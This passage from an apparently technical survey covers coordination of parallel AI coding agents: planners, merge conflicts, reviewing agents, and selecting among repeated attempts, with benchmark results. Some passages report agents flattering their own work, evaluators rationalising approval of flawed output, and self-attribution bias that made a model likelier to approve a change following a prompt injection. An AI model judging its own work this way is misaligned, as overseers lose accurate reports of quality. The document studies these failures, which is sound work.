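| One agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two in parallel, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Two in parallel, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Two in parallel, with messages and each other's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

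The gap between one agent and two parallel agents persists with the newer models, and it's widest when both requests change the same code. Improving each agent's separate work doesn't close the gap. In one variant, each parallel Opus agent could debug against the tests for its own request. Each agent's change passed those tests in 98% of the contradictory cases, but the merged program satisfied both requests in only 38%. A single agent with all the tests satisfied both in 98%.

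Mediratta and colleagues found both textual and semantic conflicts in the failed Opus runs. In 58% of the failed contradictory cases, each half worked alone but no way of combining them worked, and nearly all of these cases had a textual conflict. The complementary cases failed mostly through semantic conflicts. In 53% of those failures, the halves merged cleanly but did not match on a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data.

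The delegation row is the closest to a system led by a designer agent. Delegation does far better than two unaware agents, presumably because one agent has read both requests before the work starts. But the researchers chose cases that need coordination, so we can't use these percentages to predict how often an ordinary project would fail.

### Separate files and a fixed merge order

A designer can prevent many conflicts when it divides the work. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested this with a planner for Nerveplane, a coordination system that Muku built. Every piece of work $i$ comes with a scope $\sigma(i)$, the files it will write, and a list $c(i)$ of the interfaces it uses. Two pieces may run at the same time only if their scopes don't overlap:

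$$\sigma(i) \cap \sigma(j) = \varnothing.$$

If piece $i$ changes something on piece $j$'s list, the planner schedules $i$ to merge first and tells the executor on $j$ what the new interface will look like. This approach combines the dependency graphs and early interface decisions described in the previous section.

Muku compared the planner against no coordination and against a system that warns an executor once it detects a teammate's edit. The merged program worked in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, in four with warnings and in all nine with the planner. When the scripted executors took turns, the warnings worked as well as the planner. When they worked at the same time, the warnings came too late to prevent the damage.

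Muku then repeated one scenario with real agents. One agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents, while another wrote code to add up the invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, none of 15 with warnings and all 15 with the planner. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the merged program worked in three of five runs with the planner.

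These results seem less impressive given the difference in information. The warning indicated only that a teammate might be editing a file, whereas the planner gave the exact new format. Even an early warning wouldn't have let an executor use a format it didn't know. Muku didn't test a detailed warning that came late, so the experiment can't separate the value of good timing from the value of good information. Muku also used handwritten scopes, whereas in a real project the designer would have to predict which files each piece will touch. The agents did respect their scopes, and none of five touched a file that belonged to another.

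Before work starts, a designer can give each executor its own files, write down any interface that will change and decide the merge order, but it can't plan for a rule it doesn't know about. If the bulk update in the price example went into its own file, its scope wouldn't overlap with the cache's. The planner would see no dependency either, because the update writes straight to the database and uses none of the functions that the cache changes. Separate files might make this fault harder to find, because no textual conflict would prompt anyone to look at the two changes together. If the designer knows that a cache is coming, it can tell every executor whose code writes prices to make that code clear the cache. Otherwise, the fault will turn up only after the merge, and only if a test or a reviewer checks for it.

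When two pieces of work have to change the same function, the designer can run them one after the other. In ParallACT, letting the second Opus agent start from the first one's finished code raised success on contradictory cases from 16% to 54%, for about the same number of tokens. The project takes longer, and the second agent may damage the first one's work. In 23% of contradictory handovers, the second agent deleted at least half of the lines the first had added. The tests for the first request then passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% of runs without such deletions.

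When agents could see who had made the earlier edits, the share of handovers with heavy deletions doubled from 15% to 30%. Mediratta and colleagues had expected this information to make agents more careful. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. A designer could explain the purpose of the earlier change in the second assignment, which seems likely to help, though the study didn't test this. The designer can find out whether the first change survived only by rerunning that change's tests afterwards.

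### Claims on tasks

Parallel agents also waste work by doing the same task twice. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) studied this with grite, Sarkar's own system, which keeps a shared record of tasks inside the Git repository. An agent can claim a task for a limited time to signal that others should leave it alone, and can look up which tasks are finished.

With 32 agents and no coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated work that another agent had already done. Having agents claim tasks before starting them reduced this only to 64%. A claim keeps two agents from working on a task at the same time, but once the first agent finishes and releases the task, another can claim it and do it again. When the agents also checked the record of finished tasks, repetition fell to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round rose from 2.33 to 8.00.

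The agents in this experiment were simple scripts that picked tasks from an abstract list. They used no language model and wrote no code. The percentages therefore don't apply to real teams, but the explanation of why claims are weak should still apply, because it depends only on what a claim records.

A designer that assigns every task itself can avoid most duplicate work by giving each task one owner before work starts and marking it finished after the merge. A record of owners and finished tasks matters more in systems like Claude Code's agent teams, where executors choose their own tasks. Neither arrangement helps if the same work appears under two names. A task list would not have revealed the three SQL packages in Cursor's SQLite project, for example. Someone has to notice that kind of duplication in the code.

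### Messages between executors

Messages between agents helped little in ParallACT, though they are the natural remedy for whatever the designer didn't foresee. On contradictory cases, Opus agents succeeded 20% of the time when they were told they had a peer and given a shared file for messages, compared with 16% when they were unaware of each other. The best variant, which gave each agent an inbox and told it to announce and settle every change before continuing, reached 32% but used more than twice as many tokens as a single agent doing both tasks. The open-weight models showed small but fairly consistent gains.

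In 88% of the contradictory conversations, the agents discussed the code in dispute, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they often didn't read messages in time. They never read about a third of them, and read only 21–23% before their first edit, because they tended to check for messages at the start and end of their work. This may explain much of the difference from STALE, where a message recovered 82% of runs. In STALE, the agent had the message in time, and the message described a change that was already complete.

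Telling each agent the other's request made far more difference than the channel did. Success on contradictory cases rose to 56%, close to a single agent's 62%. In 85% of these conversations, the agents decided which of them would own the disputed code, and textual conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, against 29% for the rest.

A designer knows every assignment, so before work starts it can show each executor the others' requests and name an owner for shared code. The changes can still fail together. Some pairs in ParallACT agreed on a correct joint design but failed because one agent changed variable names or the order of imports, or because each left the merging to the other. An executor can't detect these failures from its own copy of the code, so somebody has to test the merged program.

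## How are finished pieces checked and merged?

A finished piece has to move from the executor's worktree into the main branch. On the way, the executor tests it, another agent may review it, someone resolves any textual conflicts, and the designer or the harness tests the combined program. Systems differ in which of these steps they include and which agent carries them out.

### From the worktree to the main branch

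In CAID, the system with one manager and a few engineers, executors test their work before the manager merges it. Suppose the executor working on C, the to-do application's screen, has finished its menu. It runs the tests that directly use the files it changed. If it can't tell which tests those are, it runs the project's default test command or at least starts the program. It has to fix every failure before it commits. The manager then tries to merge the commit. If an earlier merge of B, the server logic, changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict. The executor on C then pulls the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits the change again.

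The manager normally merges without reading the code closely. Geng and Neubig also tried having it review every engineer's work in each round. The pass rate was 60.2% with these reviews and 55.1% without, but the runtime rose from about 37 minutes to 61. They made this comparison on only a handful of their library tasks while developing the system, so the gain in pass rate is uncertain. The longer runtime makes sense because engineers work in parallel but the manager merges their work one piece at a time.

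### Who resolves a conflict?

When two executors change the same lines, CAID has the one that finished second resolve the conflict, although the first is just as responsible for the overlap. The second executor understands its own change, but it has to work out from the code why the first executor changed those lines.

Cursor has tried three other arrangements. At first, its browser project had an integrator, a single agent that checked quality across the whole project and merged everyone's work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and changing its instructions didn't help, so Cursor removed it and left conflicts to the workers. In January 2026, Cursor wrote that workers "were already capable of handling conflicts themselves". But by July, Lin wrote that "worker agents are bad at this", because they either overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Cursor's newer system has a neutral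 agent resolve each conflict on behalf of both workers.

Lin doesn't explain the change of view, but the posts suggest some reasons for it. In January, Cursor was comparing the workers with an integrator that delayed all of them. The workers did well by that standard, since a worker that overwrites another's change doesn't delay the others. Cursor also expected agents to collide sometimes and relied on the code stabilizing afterwards. That became harder to rely on when Cursor gave the old system the SQLite task and conflicts in one run kept accelerating until Lin paused it. The newer system also makes about 1,000 commits a second at its peak, as many as the browser system made in an hour.

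Unlike the integrator, the neutral agent is needed only when changes collide. Every change now passes through Cursor's own version-control software, which can detect a collision and bring in the agent. Changes that don't collide can be merged directly.

Other evidence supports the view that workers resolve merge conflicts poorly. When Mediratta and colleagues had one agent continue from another's finished code, the second agent often deleted much of the first one's work. Yan gives merge conflicts as an example of a problem that a smaller model might always need to refer to a stronger one. But nobody seems to have compared the four arrangements on the same conflicts. A neutral agent has no reason to favour either side, but it starts with no knowledge of either change, and Lin doesn't say what information it receives. In a small team, the designer could show it the assignments behind both changes.

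### Does every commit have to be correct?

A team building the to-do feature can easily test the program after every merge. If the test suite takes two minutes and each change has to pass on top of the one before it, the team can merge at most 30 changes an hour. That is plenty for five pieces but far too few for Cursor's browser. Testing changes in batches raises the limit, but when a batch fails, someone has to find out which change caused the failure.

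Cursor tried requiring every commit to be completely correct. According to Lin, a single typo or changed function could then stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many got in each other's way. Cursor dropped the requirement and let workers continue with their tasks, on the assumption that another agent would soon fix the problem. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, though the code was perhaps rarely free of errors.

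A simple formula shows when this can work. If agents make $\lambda$ commits an hour, a fraction $p$ of them break something, and a break lasts $t$ hours on average before someone fixes it, the average number of unfixed breaks is

$$N = \lambda \, p \, t.$$

If agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 1% of them are faulty and each repair takes six minutes, the average number of unrepaired breaks at any time is $N = 1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$. (Lin gives no error rate or repair time, so both are invented here.) If each repair takes an hour, the average is ten. The number stays steady as long as agents keep finding and fixing errors at the same speed.

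The formula also shows the weakness of the approach. An error that stops the program compiling gets fixed quickly because it interferes with other agents' work. The outdated price in the cache example from the previous section doesn't interfere with their work, so $t$ has no limit and errors of that kind accumulate.

Lin concludes that a system like this needs a separate "green" branch, where all the checks pass. An agent regularly copies the current code there and cleans it up before release. This keeps known errors away from users, but the agent can only fix errors that a test or a reviewer has found. In the July post, Lin is more cautious, warning that errors accumulate in long runs and that the system has to correct small mistakes before other code depends on them.

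However, agents can recover from a surprising amount of visible damage. In a later browser run, Cursor's agents reorganised the whole program into many separate packages. This badly broke the code, but they had it mostly working again within a few days.

### Overgrown files and core code

Sometimes many agents edit the same file. Each adds a few lines, but none is responsible for the file's size. Eventually the file becomes slow to compare and merge, and constantly causes conflicts. Cursor lets workers flag such a file. The system then blocks new commits (presumably only to that file) while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones. In the to-do application, the agent might split one long file of task functions into separate files for storage, dates and export.

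The opposite problem is code that no agent will change. Lin thinks models have learned from working alongside people to leave a program's core alone, even when it needs to change. Cursor therefore lets workers break the core on purpose. If a worker thinks a core change is worthwhile, it can make a small edit outside its assignment and leave a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that encounters one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own piece.

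This rules out requiring every commit to be correct, since the worker's edit is expected to break other code. It also works only for changes that cause compile errors, such as renaming a function. If a value switches from dollars to cents but keeps the same name and type, the code still compiles, and no error leads anyone to the comment. The designer has to announce a change like that in advance, as Muku's planner did.

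### Reviewing agents

A reviewing agent reads a finished change and reports problems, including ones that no test covers. Cognition uses one called Devin Review to check the work of its coding agent, Devin. Yan reports that Devin Review catches an average of two bugs per pull request, and that about 58% of them are severe bugs, such as logic errors and security holes. The two agents often go through several rounds, with new bugs turning up each time, before a person looks at the code.

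Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer hasn't seen any of the coding agent's context. Yan gives two explanations. The first is that a reviewer without the instructions has to work out from the code what it does, so it may question something the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The second is that models make worse decisions as their context gets longer. After hours of work, the coding agent's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, whereas the reviewer starts with only the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs.

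The disadvantage is that the reviewer doesn't know which decisions were deliberate. In the to-do application, it might report that a plant watered three days late is due again too soon, although the maintainer chose to count from the due date. Devin therefore uses what it knows of the user's wishes to decide which findings to act on. Without this filter, the two agents could keep repeating the same arguments or undo what the user asked for. But the filter also lets Devin dismiss valid criticism of its own code, and Yan doesn't say how often that happens.

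Anthropic has described a system in which a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator builds the features, and an evaluator tests the running application through a browser, much as a user would. In the original version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on the criteria for finished work. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. If any of the evaluator's scores fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again.

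The Anthropic engineer who built it separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. Even as separate agents, early evaluators found real problems, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway, and they tested only the obvious cases. The engineer had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable, and even then it missed bugs in less prominent features. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

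In the game-making example, a single agent produced an application whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable, but cost over 20 times as much. The planner had also written a far more detailed specification, so the improvement wasn't all due to the evaluator. The evaluator's contribution is clearer in a later run, where the agents built a music program with Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound. By then the engineer had limited the evaluator to checks at the end of the build, because the newer model handled more of the work reliably by itself. The engineer considers an evaluator worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the model can do reliably alone.

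Cognition's and Anthropic's reviewers should find different faults. A reviewer without the specification can flag a bad instruction, but it can't detect that a requested feature is missing. Lin reports that Cursor combined reviewers that received the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the codebase, and also tried running reviewers on different models. He suspects that this variety did much to keep quality up over long runs, but gives no measurements.

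### How many bugs do reviewers miss?

Cognition's figure of two bugs found per pull request is hard to judge without knowing how many bugs there were. Later rounds found new bugs, which suggests that earlier rounds missed some, unless Devin introduced them while fixing others. To measure how many bugs a review misses, researchers need to test it on changes that contain known bugs.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, CRBugBench, built from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Each of its 1,000 tasks is a pull request with a bug that a person confirmed. Human reviewers caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were found afterwards. The reviewing agent can explore the repository and isn't told that there is a bug. A review succeeds if one of its five most serious findings describes the known bug.

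The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. Overall it found 71.9% of the known bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Its true miss rate could be higher, because the benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody ever found.

Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. In those repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, which explained about a fifth of the gap in results. Across the public tasks, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines, and they fell as changes got larger.

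When a designer splits a project among executors, each change is smaller and easier to review. But faults in how two executors' pieces work together don't show up in either set of changed lines, so it makes sense to review the merged feature as well as each piece.

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file containing it. They opened that file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in about 8% of their steps and read or searched in most of the rest. The pull request sometimes misled them. In a task from Selenium, a browser automation tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both presented it as correct. This supports Yan's case for withholding the author's explanations from the reviewer, though the benchmark always supplied the description and so couldn't test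 withholding it.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates than CRBugBench on 174 pull requests, also with one known bug each. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. The gap isn't surprising, because the models were older (the strongest was GPT-5.2) and the reviewers worked from the changed lines, using one prompt or a few rounds of self-criticism. Judging models rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer who read those comments would probably think the reviewer was working well. Cognition's count of bugs caught could be misread in the same way.

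### False alarms

CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer can fill its five places with guesses without lowering its score. Other studies suggest that wrong findings are common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers? (2026)* reports that models sometimes find errors in correct code and that more detailed prompts can make this worse. Having a reviewer criticise and revise its own findings has had mixed results. In the first version of *CR-Bench* (2026), it caught more bugs but produced more noise. In the second version, which used newer models, it raised both the detection rate and the share of useful comments.

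A false alarm in code review wastes a person's time, and it can also damage working code when agents act on reviews automatically. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then either the same model in a separate call or a different model reviewed it and submitted the original or a corrected version. The reviewer couldn't run the code.

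| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Every reviewer broke some correct solutions. This did the most harm when a weaker model reviewed a stronger one, because the stronger model's work had few errors to fix and many correct solutions to break. The best result with a reviewer was no better than Opus working alone. In a real project, rerunning the tests after each correction would catch some of the damage. The results still suggest that a reviewer should report its findings and not change the code until they are confirmed by a test or by an agent that knows the assignment.

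### Can a model review its own work?

Yan argues that using the same model to write and review code is less of a problem than having one person do both, because an agent has no ego to defend. GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own solutions in the table, and Devin Review finds real bugs in Devin's code. So a model can catch some of its own mistakes, but it's less clear how many a reviewer misses because it shares the writer's training.

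*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action more favourably when they have just produced it. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. The bias doesn't appear when a model judges someone else's code. Both bug benchmarks above use pull requests from public projects, so they can't show how a model treats its own code.

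Part of the bias may come from coding style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), three models chose between pairs of solutions to short Python problems without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while the other two models preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. Once the researchers removed differences in surface style, Claude's extra preference for its own work disappeared. Choosing between two solutions is a different task from looking for bugs. But a reviewer in a real system sees the code with its style intact, so if style is the cause, starting a new session won't remove the bias.

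In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared several kinds of reviewer on 30 pieces of code and text, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Reviewing in a new session was only slightly better than reviewing in the original conversation, and the difference could easily be chance. Yan's claim about clean contexts could still hold, since these pieces were short and Devin's sessions can last for hours.

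Two reviews by Opus in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Different models also overlapped less in what they found than repeated reviews by one model did. That is what shared blind spots would produce, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Even the mixed pair overlapped more than chance would predict. Opus found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have found

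$$1 - (1 - 0.373)(1 - 0.427) \approx 64\%.$$

Song's results need caution because a keyword-based program decided which findings were correct, and the records of the same-model reviews could not be verified.

CRBugBench tests on a larger scale whether mixing models helps. Yang and colleagues had an agent collect several independent reviews and combine them into one list. The table shows the percentage of known bugs among the top five findings, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model.

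| Arrangement | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people missed | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6 | 49.0 | $1.50–2.03 |
| One review, with a prompt asking for a fuller list | 71.3 | 54.0 | $1.36–1.81 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 68.0 | 53.6 | $5.14–7.48 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 70.4 | 53.6 | $8.07–11.47 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8 | 52.8 | $5.57–6.91 |

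The three different models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) did no better than three copies of one model, and a single reviewer with a changed prompt beat every group. The three models come from two companies but may still share many blind spots, as they did in the Selenium task. The agent that combined the reviews may also have dropped some correct findings.

None of this tests Cursor's main idea of giving reviewers different information as well as different models. For a reviewer like GPT-5.6 Sol, asking for a fuller list is the simplest thing to try first, though someone has to check the additional findings. The same prompt hardly helped Opus 5, which already reported about twice as many problems by default.

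## What is gained when several executors attempt the same task?

Tests and reviews can show that an executor's work is wrong, but someone then has to fix it. The designer can instead give the same piece to several executors from the start and keep the best version. This is usually called best-of-n, where n is the number of attempts. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile for a piece such as the to-do application's server logic (B) depends on how often at least one attempt is correct and how often the designer then picks a correct one.

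### Coverage

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.4, five attempts give $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%.

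That result assumes every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that an executor succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 40% of the time on average. Five attempts solve almost everything in the first half and nothing in the second, so coverage is just under 50%, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%.

Real tasks look more like the second case. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) ran a cheap model up to 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues with hidden tests that check whether a patch (a proposed code change) is correct. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues. If all the issues had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 58% between them. They solved 29.6%, and it took 250 attempts to reach 56%.

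Those results were still impressive for 2024, when the best system solved 43% in one attempt. Five attempts by the cheap model also solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. But the comparison favours repeated attempts, because an issue counted as solved if any of the patches passed the hidden tests. A real team doesn't have hidden tests it can use to choose a patch.

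Researchers usually measure coverage by making more attempts than they need and counting. If $c$ out of $N$ attempts at a task were correct, the chance that a random choice of $k$ includes at least one correct attempt is

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For example, if two of five attempts were correct, there are ten ways to choose a pair of attempts, and three of those pairs contain no correct attempt. Coverage with two attempts is therefore 70% for that task. Brown and colleagues calculate this for each task and then average the results, so they don't have to assume that all tasks are equally hard.

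### Why varied attempts help

Executors that run the same model on the same assignment tend to make the same mistakes. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compared five attempts at each issue in a set and found that failed attempts often targeted the same places in the code, even when the agents had reached them by different steps. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system for repairing security holes, found that most agents stopped producing new successful patches after about five runs.

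A second model may solve some tasks that the first can't. Suppose model X succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Model Y has the same success rates, but X can solve only half of the tasks that Y can. Five attempts by X would solve about 50% of the tasks, while three by X and two by Y would solve about 74%.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested ten small models from five families on short programs and bug fixes in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*. Together, the models could solve up to 83% more problems than the best one alone. Larger models may differ less. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also cites a study which found that models' errors become more alike as the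 models get better.

The designer can also vary the instructions or the plan. For B, it could tell one executor to create the next task when the user ticks off the current one, and another to store a rule and work out the dates whenever the application shows the list. If the first plan has a flaw, the second executor may avoid it. *SWE-Manager* (2026) describes a system that compares written proposals before anyone writes code, so only the chosen one has to be built. This takes much less work than building every version, but the selector has no working program to test.

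Variety also has a cost. A weaker model or an odd plan adds more wrong patches, and the selector has to reject them.

### How the selector limits the gain

Suppose again that each attempt is correct 40% of the time. The designer runs the tests on every patch and picks one at random from those that pass. Every correct patch passes, but so do 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones pass, so about 69% of the passing patches (40 of 58) are correct.

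With five attempts, the chance that at least one patch passes is $1-0.42^5$, or 98.7%. The designer therefore ends up with a correct patch in $0.987 \times 0.69 \approx 68\%$ of cases. More attempts make it almost certain that some patch will pass, but they don't make a passing patch more likely to be correct. If $f$ is the share of wrong patches that pass, the limit is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

No number of attempts can take the result above 69% here. Better tests can, as the last column of the table shows.

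| Attempts | At least one is correct | Designer picks a correct one, if 30% of wrong patches pass | Designer picks a correct one, if 10% of wrong patches pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| 5 | 92% | 68% | 83% |
| 10 | 99% | 69% | 87% |

Repeated attempts can do harm when the executors can't solve a task. A single wrong patch has a 30% chance of passing the tests, but with five wrong patches, the chance that at least one passes is 83% if their errors are independent. The designer is then much more likely to merge a faulty patch instead of finding out that the task was too hard.

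*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that extra attempts help less when the tests used to choose among them accept wrong code. The researchers had models write short functions, kept the ones that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then checked those with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more wrong functions that passed the ordinary tests. For some of these models, no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. With a penalty for each wrong function delivered, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when the compute used was ignored. If the penalty for a wrong function was larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number was sometimes zero. These numbers apply only to short functions and older models, but the limit applies to any selector that accepts some wrong work.

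Tests can also reject correct patches. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same patch. The tests for 35 of 122 problems in a programming-contest collection rejected at least one solution listed as correct. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring how often tests reject correct patches or accept wrong ones. It has 619 tasks, with 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones.

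### Ways of choosing

The project's existing tests are an obvious place to start, since nobody needs to write anything new and the designer only has to run them once per attempt. Their main weakness is that they were written before the change. They can show that an executor has broken the calendar export, for example, but they don't check whether repeating tasks work, so a patch that does nothing would pass.

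Executors can write tests for the new behaviour along with their patches. Running every executor's tests on every patch gives much more information than running them only on that executor's own patch, but with ten attempts it takes 100 runs instead of ten. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes Codev, a system that checks each patch against tests from other attempts. The typical error is a test that repeats its author's misunderstanding. For example, if an executor wrongly counts a repeating task from the day the user ticks it off, its test will reject a correct patch that counts from the due date.

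Another option is to vote on behaviour. The designer runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and takes one from the largest group. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, did this after generating up to a million programs per problem, and used a trained model to create the test inputs. Agentless, an influential early system for fixing GitHub issues, used a simpler vote. It discarded patches that failed the existing tests or a new test reproducing the bug, then submitted the most common remaining patch.

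Voting needs no judging model, but someone has to supply useful inputs and run every program on them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, which Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the "popularity trap". They did better with a strategy that favoured varied solutions, but it kept several candidates for each problem, so one still had to be chosen. Voting also misses the rare correct answers that extra attempts produce. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on a set of maths problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

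Comparing the text of the answers can also split the vote between correct patches that are written differently. Vote splitting probably happened in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), where agents voted on each step of a website task. On one of the two benchmarks, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate per step to 15.1% with twenty.

A trained verifier is a model that has learned from patches known to be correct or wrong. It scores each new patch, and the designer keeps the highest-scoring one. Scoring is quick and needn't involve running the code, but someone first has to collect and label the training examples. The verifier may also do badly on code unlike its training data. In the maths experiment by Brown and colleagues, choosing answers by a trained model's scores stopped improving results at around 100 attempts, much as voting did.

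A judging model reads the task and the patches and picks the best patch. It can compare patches in pairs, keeping the winner each time to compare with the next patch, so five attempts take four comparisons. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested pairwise comparison, voting, and having an agent judge each of its own attempts separately. All three methods did worse than coverage would allow. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that judging the whole list at once worked best among the methods it compared. Judging takes at least one model call, and more if it is done in pairs. The judge tends to go wrong when a patch looks convincing but has a fault that only shows when the program runs. Letting the judge run code should help.

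Finally, a person can choose between the versions using knowledge that the request left out. The maintainer of the to-do application may know, for example, that most users have fixed weekly chores. But reading several versions of the same change takes time. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, had doubts about running several agents because he already found it hard to keep up with reviewing the work of one. Someone who has to compare five long patches may also pick the one that is easiest to read.

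### Selectors compared on the same patches

The fairest way to compare selectors is to have them all choose from the same patches, which keeps coverage constant. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the patches, along with a test script for each one.

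Picking a patch at random would have solved 45.8% of the issues, while 69.8% had at least one correct patch. (If all the issues had been equally hard, ten attempts would have covered over 99%.) The researchers tried four selectors, all of which did better than a random pick:

- Choosing the patch that passed the most test scripts worked better than having a model read all ten patches.
- Using the tests to cut the list to three and then having a model choose worked better than either method alone.
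- The best result came from letting the model write and run new tests to tell those three apart. This solved 57.4%, which is about half of the possible improvement over a random pick.

The whole experiment cost about $2,300, or $4.58 per issue. Selection made up less than 6% of that, and writing the patches and tests made up nearly 80%. So at least in this system, choosing carefully was much cheaper than adding more attempts.

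Ehrlich and colleagues also combined their chosen patches with those from four other leading systems. Coverage rose to 80.8%, but the selected patches solved only 66.2%. The best of the five systems alone solved 62.8%, and a random pick would have solved 60.9%. Selection achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over a random pick this time, so the extra variety improved coverage much more than the final result.

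*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with stronger systems. It uses patches from six public leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified and from seven models for a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows the number of issues solved by each method of producing a final patch. The times exclude writing the original patches.

| Way of producing the final patch | Verified (500 issues) | Multilingual (300 issues) | Time per issue |
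|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick, on average | 388 | 212 | – |
| Best single system, known only afterwards | 396 | 218 | – |
| Most common identical patch | 384 | 217 | under 1 ms |
| The same vote, after running existing tests | 392 | 222 | about 386 s |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 | 219 | under 1 ms |
| Judging model picks one | 396 | 214 | 1.3 s |
| The same model writes a combined patch | 317 | 183 | 6.0 s |
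| PatchFusion, the researchers' own method | 426 | 236 | 3 ms |
| At least one patch is correct | 443 | 263 | – |

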